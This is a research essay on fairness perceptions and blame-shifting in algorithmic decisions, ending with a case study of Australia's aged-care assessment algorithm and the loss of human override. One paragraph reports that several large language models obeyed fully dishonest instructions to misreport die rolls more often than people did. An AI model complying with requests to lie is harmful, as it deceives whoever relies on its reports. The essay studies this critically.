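Their largest experiment suggests that emphasising numbers reduces perceived fairness more than using an algorithm does. They told 1,654 employees of a private university about a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either a team or an algorithm would run it, and it would emphasise either measurable things, such as hours worked, or personal qualities, such as leadership. Employees rated the team's process slightly fairer than the algorithm's (3.52 against 3.35). The gap between emphasising qualities (3.58) and emphasising numbers (3.30) was somewhat larger, and it appeared whether people or software ran the process.

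Newman and colleagues also tested whether disclosing the criteria makes an evaluation seem fairer. They had 213 students prepare for a recorded job interview that the students believed was real. Each student was told whether an algorithm or a human professional would score the recording, and some were also told what the evaluator would look for, including the quality of their past accomplishments, their posture and their tone of voice. Knowing the criteria made the human evaluation seem fairer but didn't change how fair the algorithm's seemed. Students who weren't told the criteria rated the two about equally fair.

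In discussing the results, the researchers observe that people seem to "psychologically remove humans from the equation" when they think about algorithms. They suggest an experiment that varies how aware participants are of who wrote the software. That would be valuable because people who object to being reduced to a number might instead object to the person who chose the number.

### Work that seems to come from a machine

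A 15-day experiment in a Chinese warehouse had the opposite result. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) ran it with the online retailer Alibaba and reported it in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes the setup. Workers called pickers walk the shelves collecting the items on a list. Before the experiment, they took printed lists from a pile on a table. During it, a manager handed lists to half of a group of 50 pickers, while the other half scanned a bar code and received theirs on a device. An algorithm set everyone's lists by the same rule.

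Workers who thought an algorithm was assigning their work rated the process about one standard deviation fairer, a large difference. They also picked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. The effect lasted beyond the first day, when novelty might have explained it, and the researchers found it again with different workers. The gains were largest among workers especially sensitive to fairness.

Fifty workers is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't show how much the algorithm encouraged one group and how much the manager discouraged the other. A picker who sees a manager choose a list may suspect that the manager's friends get easier ones. That suspicion was false here because the manager had no influence over the lists, so the group that dealt with the manager was misled about who had power over them. Neither group dealt with whoever had chosen the assignment rule. The warehouse paid its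 workers by the hour, so the employer got the immediate benefit of the faster picking.

Telling employees about an algorithm can also backfire. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* reports a field experiment on companies' use of AI to evaluate employees and recommend improvements. The experiment found strong evidence for two opposing effects. AI's better analysis can make feedback more useful and raise productivity, but employees who learn that the feedback came from AI may think less of it and become less productive. An employer that uses algorithms both to assign work and to evaluate it might therefore do best to tell employees about the first and not the second. This fits Lee's division between mechanical and human tasks, and it means that an organisation can benefit from concealing a machine's role as well as from using a machine as cover for its own decisions.

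### Machine judges and a chance to be heard

People expect a judge to listen, which makes a court a hard test of whether they find a machine's decision fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked a large sample of Americans to rate the fairness of proceedings in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. They varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether the person affected had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. Participants rated proceedings before human judges as fairer, a difference the researchers call the human–AI fairness gap.

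A hearing raised the ratings of both human and machine judges, so the gap might remain if every court offered one. But participants thought a machine that held a hearing could be about as fair as a human who did not. An interpretable decision could similarly make up the difference. This matters for the many minor disputes that now get no proper hearing. An exploratory analysis suggested that people preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether the judge understood the litigant's position, or gave the litigant a voice, explained less of the gap. If that is right, the gap could shrink as people see evidence that machines are accurate.

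People reading about a hearing presumably assume that what the litigant says could change the result. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who held that adjudication is distinctive because people take part in it through evidence and reasoned argument. The care agency could invite Dora to record a statement about her husband's back, and she might feel better for having made it, but it couldn't change the result of a formula with three inputs. A system that can read the statement could take it into account if the agency lets it.

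Human review can also close the fairness gap. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. The gap disappeared among participants who read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final authority, even when that human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. The previous experiments on automation bias make this warning more serious, because a reviewer can reassure the public while missing most of the machine's errors.

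The reassurance was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. This may be because a human judge is less comforting to people who have less confidence in the courts.

Newman and colleagues found a different result for bonus decisions. They told 189 people about a company whose human resources team could adjust an algorithm's bonuses by up to 10%, and participants considered this much like leaving everything to the algorithm. They thought better of a team that made its own decision and could consult an algorithm. This is compatible with the court finding if people respond to who has the final authority. The human in the court case could reject the recommendation outright, however little effort they made, while the human resources team could only change a bonus slightly. If so, an organisation could make its decisions seem fairer by giving reviewers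 full formal authority but no time to use it.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a similar pattern when they studied how a city might detect illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then showed 223 participants different versions of the system. Participants considered a combination of human and machine more able and better intentioned than full automation, and those who thought the decision-maker able and honest tended to think the process fair. Neither the use of public data nor the choice between fixed rules and estimated probabilities had a clear effect of its own. Those choices can determine whom the city accuses, yet participants paid more attention to whether a human was involved. This result is less certain than the one from the courts, because earlier similar comparisons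 had been inconclusive.

### When an impersonal decision is easier to accept

Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from a review by Starke and colleagues and from later work that attitudes to AI depend on the context and that good design can change them. The context includes the type of task and what people think of the human they would otherwise face. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that workers who expect biased treatment from human managers particularly value an AI system's consistency. These workers compare the machine with a manager they distrust, rather than an ideal one. This helps explain why Lee's participants, who had no reason to distrust the imaginary manager, preferred the manager in hiring.

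People's reactions also depend on whether the decision favours them, though the evidence is less consistent. In experiments at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, participants imagined a workplace dispute, such as a colleague taking credit for their work, which a human manager or an AI system then decided for or against them. Choi and Chao (2021), in *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, reported that people took an unfavourable decision better from AI because it seemed fairer, but took a favourable one worse because AI seemed less sociable. The university's later summary of six experiments with more than 2,500 people (HKUST, 2026) also reports that they accepted bad news more readily from AI. They saw the AI as unemotional, and reminding them that AI can be biased weakened this effect.

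*Thumbs Up or Down*, which covers eleven studies of companies' decisions about consumers, found a similar result for favourable decisions. People were less pleased when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did, because it is easier to take credit for a favourable decision made by a human. The difference was smaller for rejections, but people still did not react better to the algorithm. Newman's participants rated an algorithm as less fair than managers even for layoffs. However, they were judging as observers, while the Hong Kong participants imagined that they had lost a bonus or a promotion themselves and might have suspected the manager of bias.

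An organisation seems to lose less by being impersonal when it refuses people than when it accepts them, and in some settings being impersonal helps, though it would be too strong to say that people generally prefer a machine to refuse them. The care agency therefore has more reason to mention an objective score in Dora's letter than in Ana's.

Explanations help in some experiments and not in others. People rated machine judges more highly when their decisions were interpretable, and Engel cites work by Henning and Langenbach in which giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer. But the students awaiting a video interview were no happier with an algorithm when they knew what it would assess. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studied people dividing goods with an algorithm's help. Clear standards alone did not make the division seem fairer,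 and explaining the outcome sometimes made it seem fairer and sometimes less fair.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an explanation. A list of inputs shows people what the system measured but doesn't give the reason those measurements should settle their case. Dora could learn every input to the formula and still not know that she was ruled out because of the budget. A good explanation can also make someone angrier if it reveals that the decision was worse than they had thought.

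Giving people control over the result worked more reliably. When Lee and colleagues let participants change how the algorithm had divided things among them, perceived fairness improved across the board. Participants could adjust the result for circumstances the algorithm did not know about, and they came to see that no division would satisfy everyone. This remedy most clearly moves power to the people affected, but it is also the hardest to apply to a care allowance, because Dora cannot renegotiate her score with Ana, Boris and Chen.

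### From seeming fair to being obeyed

Researchers often justify measuring perceived fairness by its consequences. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite Tyler's finding that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, and Engel thinks compliance depends most on how people feel officials and courts have treated them. But that research mostly concerns human authorities. Lee's participants and those in both studies of machine judges only rated stories, and nobody had to pay a fine or return to court. Newman's university employees said they would feel slightly less attached to an employer that used the algorithm (3.63 compared with 3.80), but that doesn't mean they would resign.

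The warehouse experiment is much stronger evidence because it measured work. It shows that a procedure that seems fair can make people more productive, at least where they already have to do what they are told. Other experiments with real work or money have had less clear results. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* reports that 504 online workers did not differ significantly in performance, motivation or sense of fairness under AI or human management. If workers accept less money from an AI manager than from a human one, their tolerance benefits the company that set the pay.

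In *Ruled by robots* (2024), participants did tasks for money and chose whether a person or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute the earnings. According to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, 64% chose the algorithm, but participants were generally happier with decisions made by people. They tolerated a loss if the algorithm followed some recognisable principle of fairness and reacted very negatively if it followed none. A government and its critics could therefore both cite the study truthfully, the government for the majority's choice of the algorithm and the critics for the lower satisfaction with its decisions.

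Engel describes an experiment he ran with two colleagues that comes closest to testing whether having a say makes people comply, though it did not involve AI. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which would go to one of ten organisations. The more influence they had over the choice, the more honestly they paid. But most of them expected the others to choose recipients they found acceptable, so Engel concludes that they valued influence mainly because it let them send the money where they wanted. By that reasoning, a hearing that never changes a decision would not make people comply for long.

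Dora's case differs from all of these because the agency's decision does not require her to do anything, so to the agency, compliance means not appealing. If an impersonal letter makes refused applicants less likely to appeal, the agency will see few complaints and may conclude that its scores are right. It could test this by randomly sending some applicants a letter that mentions only the score and others a letter explaining that the finance director set the cut-off to fit the budget. It would then count how many people appeal after each letter and how many of them turn out to be right.

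## Experiments on who gets blamed when a machine decides

If people like Dora start to complain, the finance director would presumably prefer that they blame the software. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they would. The clearest evidence that someone can escape blame by handing over a decision comes from a game that involves no machines.

### Delegating to another person

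Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to share 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and player B 9 points each and the other two, called receivers, 1 each. A could also hand the choice to B, who could not refuse. Afterwards, one receiver could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

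In another version, A could delegate to a die instead of to B, and everyone knew the die had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A delegated and the die produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

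A escaped more than two-thirds of the punishment by delegating to B. The A players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish and only 17% did when receivers could not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, because 40% of the B players who made the decision chose the unfair split.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by how much each player's move raises the chance of the unfair split. Suppose a receiver initially puts this chance at 30% and expects a typical B to choose the unfair split 40% of the time. A raises the chance from 30% to 40% by delegating, and B raises it from 40% to 100% by choosing the unfair split. A contributed 10 of the 70 percentage points, so A carries a seventh of the responsibility and B carries the rest. This measure predicted punishment better than theories based on dislike of inequality or on repaying unkindness.

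The measure counts only people, so A cannot share responsibility with a die. The receivers only partly agreed, since they punished A less for using the die than for choosing the unfair split directly. But the people who set up the scoring system chose numbers that made it certain the agency would refuse anyone with Dora's answers, so to them the system is not much like a die. The score can seem like chance only to someone who doesn't know how they chose those numbers.

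A delegate can attract blame without real power. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, reports that people punished an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, and punished the delegator less. They did not shift blame this way when the intermediary only started a random draw. This is consistent with Porter's view that officials exposed to criticism are safer citing a number than appearing to decide.

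Delegating the announcement of a decision can backfire. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting blame?* that receivers punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more when the spokesperson, rather than the decision-maker, announced an unfair split and there was room to shift blame. Spokespeople tended to express regret instead of explaining why the decision was necessary, and receivers seem to have seen this as an attempt to shift blame. A letter saying the agency is very sorry about Dora's score might arouse the same suspicion.

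### Delegating to a machine

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 people at a German university solve ten picture puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's bonus. The delegate was another participant for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the participants did. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to four euros.

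People were forgiving on average, and added something even when they had lost the bonus.

| Available delegate | Average reward when the decision-maker's own answer was wrong | Average reward when the delegate's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| An algorithm | 8.53 | 12.96 |

People gained 4.43 units by delegating a failure to the algorithm, which was statistically significant, and 0.97 units by delegating it to a person, which was not. Feier and colleagues do not report a test of whether the two gains differ from each other, so these results do not establish that an algorithm protects people better than a human delegate does. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

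The human delegates in this experiment may have provided little protection from blame because they had done nothing immoral. They were students who at worst misread a puzzle, whereas Player B in Zurich took money from the receivers.

The participants did not seem to notice that the algorithm offered any protection. Of those who could delegate to it, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, but the difference was not significant. Participants delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

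People may also delegate to feel less responsible, even if nobody can punish them. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) tested this in a game with 399 participants. A player could choose 5 units for everyone, or 6 for themselves and 1 for a recipient. Some players decided alone. Others had a partner, and the unfair split took effect only if both chose it. The partner was either a person or a computer that chose the unfair split as often as people had in earlier rounds of the game.

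On a scale from 0 to 100, players with a human partner rated their own responsibility for the outcome 14 points lower than players who decided alone. Replacing the human partner with a computer did not significantly change that rating, feelings of guilt or how often people chose the unfair split. Players did feel more responsible for what their fellow decision-maker earned when a computer made that person's choice. Kirchkamp and Strobel deliberately made the computer's behaviour easy to understand, so their result may not apply to systems that are hard to understand.

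*Hiding Behind Machines* also describes an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, who co-wrote the paper. Observers rewarded people less for delegating to a computer than to a human, whatever the outcome, so using a machine can count against someone even when nothing goes wrong.

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* replaced the simple computer with ChatGPT. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and about 35% chose to involve the chatbot even though it made the experiment much longer. Those who involved it gave significantly less than those who didn't. This comparison alone doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone give less, because less generous people may have been more likely to choose it.

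### Outrage at discrimination

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues studied a more serious wrong than the incorrect answers in the puzzle experiment. Most of their eight studies concerned an invented company, AeonTech, that hired almost no women as software engineers because women got lower ratings in the first screening of applications. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others read that an algorithm did.

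In one study with 770 participants, outrage at the screener's actions averaged 73 out of 100 when the screener was a human specialist and 61 when it was an algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for the difference. Bigman and colleagues found the same pattern for race and age discrimination, and among Norwegian technology workers. The pattern was strongest in the workers who said they knew most about AI, so ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain it.

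AeonTech itself benefited much less from using an algorithm. Before participants learned of any discrimination, they were more outraged at the company if it used an algorithm (24) than if it used a specialist (11). Afterwards the figures were 65 and 60, which was not a significant difference. Outrage rose less when the algorithm discriminated, but it started from a higher level.

In other studies, using an algorithm did give companies some protection from blame. When participants compared two companies that discriminated, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 compared with 60). They also gave a company less credit for promoting equality if an algorithm was responsible. In the last study, which included only men, participants rated AeonTech's liability for intentional discrimination at 49 when an algorithm had screened the applications and 67 when a person had.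 They had read that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice, so they may have been applying that test. American law also allows some claims based on a practice's discriminatory effects, without proof of intent.

One of the studies varied what participants knew about the software's developers. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.85 when a human had discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm had. It rose to 5.83 if the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 if it came from a firm that women had founded and that paid both sexes equally. People were about as angry about the software as about a human when they could attribute a bad motive to its developers. But a company could also protect itself by advertising its developers' good character without changing whom the software rejects.

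The study did not test what happens when people learn only that a particular manager chose the training data. An investigator will often find it easier to show who chose the data than to show that the manager was sexist.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports contrary evidence about motives. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The results make it less certain that people generally see machines as free of prejudice.

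### Officials who take a machine's advice

Critics of automated government have worried that officials will follow an algorithm because they can blame it if something goes wrong, and that officials who reject its advice will face extra blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested both ideas in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. They asked representative samples of Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge had decided alone, and in others the judge had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

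People blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by about 9% of the scale. Rejecting its advice raised blame by about 6%. People also blamed the algorithm when the judge had followed it, but this did not reduce the blame on the judge. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. A further experiment found no significant difference between following an algorithm and deciding alone, so the safest conclusion is that the algorithm neither protected the judge from blame nor added much to it.

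The further experiment also suggested that some participants blamed a judge more for agreeing with the algorithm because they thought the judge had abandoned the duty to use independent judgement.

Officials may still believe that an algorithm will protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame for a bad outcome to fall on the recommendation. If so, the people who design the recommendations gain influence because judges expect protection that the public may not give.

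*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reached a different result with stories about courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. In each, a person made a decision that suggested racial bias. Participants held that person less responsible if an AI system had contributed, even though they expected AI to be less accurate in these areas. Advice from another human reduced perceived responsibility by about as much.

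### Why the results conflict

Part of the answer may be the kind of wrong involved. Someone who rejects Black applicants may be prejudiced, and a machine's advice offers an innocent explanation. The judge in the drunk-driving case had made a mistake, but nobody had reason to suspect malice, so there was no bad motive to explain away. If so, using an algorithm would protect a biased recruiter from blame more than it would protect a judge who made an honest mistake.

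The person's role probably matters too. People expect a judge to weigh each case, so relying on a machine can look like a second failure on top of a bad ruling. They may expect less personal attention from a company screening hundreds of applications.

The studies also measure reactions to different targets, and someone can be less angry about an algorithm's act but just as angry with the company that used it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that concerns about harm and fairness increased people's blame of an AI system's designers and users but had little or no effect on their blame of the system. Making the system explainable did not change how much people blamed the system, its designers or its users. Explaining how a score works may therefore do little to redirect blame unless people are also told who made the choices.

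In several of these experiments, a machine had about the same effect as a human in the same position. This was true of the judge's advisers, the partners in Kirchkamp and Strobel's game and the advisers in the stories about racial bias. Organisations were using other people to deflect blame long before AI. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a crisis-management firm that advertised temporary executives who would make unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent leaders could start "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

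A machine may nevertheless be more convenient than a temporary executive, who can refuse the job or later tell a journalist who gave the orders. But Eng and Yam found in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people punish machines for wrongdoing but feel less sense of justice afterwards. Some of them may then look for a human to blame, and they may not find the right one.

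### Vague instructions and cheating

Someone who delegates to a machine may be able to benefit from dishonesty without asking for it. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in experiments reported in *Nature* in 2025. Participants were paid according to die rolls, and they instructed a machine that reported the rolls for them. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, more than 80% cheated when they only set the machine a goal, and cheating was less common when they gave it explicit rules. Delegation increased cheating even when participants had no choice about delegating, so the increase was not only due to dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

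A vague instruction makes it easier to deny having asked for a lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has explicitly requested a false report, while someone who asks the machine to earn as much as possible can expect the same report but truthfully say they never requested it. The vagueness may also make it easier for them to think of themselves as honest.

No minister would sign an order telling the care agency to refuse people whose relatives can no longer cope. But an order to prevent nursing-home admissions within a fixed budget could have that effect, and the minister could say that nobody intended it. Managers have good reasons to set goals, so a vague instruction is not evidence of bad faith. An investigator would learn more by asking what results the minister could have foreseen, whether anyone reported them, and what the minister did about them.

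Human subordinates can make a vague or dishonest plan harder to carry out. In the Zurich game, 60% of the B players who received the decision chose the fair split, although it earned them 4 fewer points. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and found that the models obeyed fully dishonest instructions more often than people did. Newer models may behave differently.

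Machines can also affect the honesty of the people they check. Protte and Mir Djawadi paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls, and either a human or a machine could check the report and impose a penalty. When the checking rules were clear, the size of people's lies did not differ significantly between human and machine checks. When the rules were ambiguous, people lied more to the machine, and they tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum. An agency that keeps its checks obscure to avoid scrutiny might therefore receive more false claims.

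### What the games leave out

Most of these experiments involve a single decision. Bartling and Fischbacher also ran their game for ten rounds. Receivers did not become harsher towards players who delegated, and delegation rose from 53% of decisions in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. But the players joined new, anonymous groups each round, so nobody could get a reputation for leaving unpleasant decisions to others. The care agency deals with the same charities and local politicians for years, and they might stop accepting the score as an excuse or get used to it.

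The receivers in Zurich also knew who had delegated and what the alternatives were. Dora cannot blame a finance director she has never heard of. The games may therefore underestimate how well a real system protects the people behind it from blame, at least until a journalist finds out who set the cut-off and why.

Courts can also change the result, because a judge can order an agency to explain itself whether or not the public is angry. In the Arkansas care case, officials admitted in court that they did not understand their own system. But a lawsuit could easily cost more than Dora's allowance of 400 a month, while a receiver in the experiment could punish someone by giving up one point.

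Organised opponents can share that burden. Bigman and colleagues point out that moral outrage encourages people to act together, so a small reduction in each person's anger could prevent a campaign from forming. The railroads and electricity companies that challenged the US Army Corps of Engineers had money at stake and the means to fight, so they did not need outrage to motivate them. Applicants for a care allowance rarely have those resources, and their carers may have little time to organise.

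## Australia's aged care assessment algorithm

An older person in Australia who wants subsidised help at home through the Support at Home programme first talks to a trained assessor, who enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm turns those answers into a funding level. Since 1 November 2025, the assessor has had no power to change that level, even when it looks plainly wrong.

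HelloCare (2025) reported that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the system, insists the tool is not AI because it applies rules set out in law. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), also describes a rules-based algorithm. The tool is therefore closer to the care agency's formula than to a chatbot. In principle, anyone with the whole formula could work out a result by hand, but the public did not have it for most of the system's first year.

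### From an interview to a funding level

Judging by the sections of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) user guide* (2026), assessors enter information about the services a person already receives, how the person functions, their general health, and their wellbeing and safety. If the answers meet certain criteria, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 standard, clinically validated tools for testing for particular problems. Those in the pilot included scales for incontinence and depression, an index of mobility, and several tests of memory and thinking.

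The tool originated in a 2021 recommendation by a Royal Commission on aged care to replace two separate assessment programmes with one. According to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) overview* (2023), the firm Health Consult started from the existing national assessment form, collected data on more than 2,000 people, and refined its prototype twice, the second time after a small trial.

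The algorithm works in three layers. Officials described them in emails and briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law.

| Layer | What the algorithm considers | Do the Aged Care Rules 2025 set it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the person can and cannot do | Yes |
| 2 | How well the person's needs are already being met | Yes |
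| 3 | "Compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others with similar abilities and similar help | No. The Rules omit the equations. |

If Dora were an older Australian, the first layer would cover the daily tasks she cannot do alone, and the second would presumably count her husband's lifting as help she already has. Her level could then depend on whether the assessor recorded that his back was failing. The third layer might add something for another difficulty, such as poor memory, but she could not have found out how much by reading the Rules.

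The missing equations are regression equations. A regression equation predicts a quantity by giving each factor a weight and adding up the results, much as the care agency's score does. Analysts choose the weights that best fit past data, but to do this they need a measure of the right answer. Hal Swerissen, a health policy academic, explains in Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* that experts provided this measure by scoring how much support someone would need, given their assessment answers. The department's briefing notes describe the algorithm as built on data from over 22,000 assessments. On Swerissen's account, this description is incomplete because it leaves out the experts' judgments about how much support the circumstances recorded in those assessments called for.

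Each level is also worth a sum of money, which assessment data cannot determine. In 2023 the department was still working out how to link recommended services to funding, and it planned to use the same data to estimate the programme's cost for the federal budget. The government therefore decides how much care a level will buy, even though the level itself may reflect clinical need.

A separate algorithm sorts people into priority categories for Support at Home, and a person's place in the queue can matter as much as the level of support they are assigned. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* cites a finding by the television programme *Four Corners* that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that an assessment had found they needed. Those deaths show how much waiting matters, but they are not evidence against the new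 rule because they occurred before assessors lost their override power.

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, an official called an assessment delegate approves a person's access to services (section 65) and decides the person's level (section 78). But the delegate must follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department interprets section 81-10 of the Rules as requiring the level the algorithm produces. On that interpretation, the delegate is responsible for the decision but cannot choose a different level.

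### How assessors lost the override

The department began a three-month pilot of the tool in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry understood that the resulting model would undergo substantial testing, which would help determine how much of the final responsibility stayed with a human decision-maker.

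Taylor Fry's opinion was mainly about a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding directly. It did not examine the model itself, and it ruled out of scope whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It urged the department to validate the data further before proceeding and not to rely on its opinion alone.

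Officials told a Senate hearing in 2026 that the decision to remove the human override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* (2026). EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department has since cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. Those assessments may have improved the algorithm, but they did not exist when the government made its decision, so they cannot have been the reason for trusting the algorithm without a human check.

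Assessors had reason to expect the opposite. In May 2025, about a year after that budget, the department's guide for its assessment workforce still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results and encouraged them to add their own recommendations. The software also had buttons for overriding a result.

The department planned to issue a new manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the Act came into force. Under the manual, an assessor could override the algorithm only to recommend a place in residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life or restorative care. An assessor recommending ongoing help at home had to accept the algorithm's result and could not, for example, move someone from level 3 to level 4.

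Officials prepared talking points for calls to the organisations that employ the assessors. The officials were to explain that the department had "clarified" when assessors could override the algorithm, and that the change rested on clear legal guidance. The same briefing included answers to expected questions, one of which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". That describes the change more accurately than "clarified" does. The law did forbid the override, but the government had designed the new system to work that way.

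The override button stayed in the software, and anyone who pressed it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any improper use with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach". Those contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, so the organisations have a strong reason to keep their staff from pressing the button.

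David Pocock, an independent senator, asked officials at the hearing what the assessors were for. The department says they use clinical judgement to fill in the tool, then work with the older person on a support plan. Both tasks take skill, but neither lets assessors act when they think the algorithm has misjudged someone.

### Consistency and limited money

The government mainly argues that people with similar needs should get similar funding. If assessors can raise funding levels, they may do so for people who argue well, or whose families do, and quieter people with the same needs will get less. Money is also limited, so if assessors often raised levels out of sympathy, the extra funding might have to come from people still in the queue. As of October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting just for an assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days.

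This is a serious argument, and it also makes impersonal rules attractive for income tax. But the algorithm guarantees consistency only in converting an assessor's answers into a level. Two assessors may still record different answers for the same person, for example if one notices confusion that the other takes for tiredness. The algorithm will then produce different levels, and neither assessor can correct the result by considering the person as a whole.

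The department's critics accuse it of blaming assessors for that first step. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* objects that the department forbids assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then holds them responsible for them. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said the department had "missed the point". The assessors risk becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they have limited control over.

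The department is right that assessors' answers matter. Taylor Fry found that assessors used the memory and thinking tests very little in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. An algorithm cannot account for dementia that nobody recorded. But it is unreasonable to expect assessors to record everything that matters without telling them how it matters, and the department only began an effort to show them how their answers contributed to the result in 2026. It may have worried that assessors who understood the weights would skew their answers to get the level they wanted. That is a real risk, but assessors are also more likely to skew their answers if they have no honest way to disagree with the result.

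The pilot included "over 22,000 assessments", but fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, which means fewer than about 660 people for each. Taylor Fry thought that most participants probably did not meet the criteria for these tests, so the low numbers are not evidence of carelessness. Still, the total is a poor guide to how much the department knew about people with these problems.

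Swerissen's broader criticism is that each of the 11 tools has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tools are combined. Errors do not always compound, because an overestimate on one test can cancel an underestimate on another. They are more likely to compound when one answer determines whether the assessor uses the next test. For example, if the early questions miss signs of depression, the assessor may never use the depression scale. Swerissen also points out that no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. He thinks the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, which would be worse than random error because it would not cancel out.

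The department also refused to make an exception for First Nations people. Its prepared answer was that assessors should consider culturally appropriate tests within the IAT. Assessors had rarely used one of these, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, in the first half of the pilot. The Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Support at Home Program* describes a wider parliamentary inquiry whose subjects include the effect on First Nations communities.

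### Complaints from families, assessors and a designer

The person who started the petition has a partner with a brain tumour, who needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on level 3 of four under the old system. After a reassessment, the algorithm assigned level 3 of eight, which the petition describes as a fraction of the previous support. The family cannot cover the difference from a pension of A$900 a fortnight, so they will give up the physiotherapy. This is one family's account. Neither the family nor an outsider reading it can tell whether the fault lay in the answers, the weights or the value the government gave to level 3, so the family does not know which to dispute.

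People with rare or fast-moving illnesses have particular reason to worry about a formula that analysts fitted to the general population of older people. *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), by the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia, reports hundreds of complaints and concerns about the tool from assessors, families and advocates.

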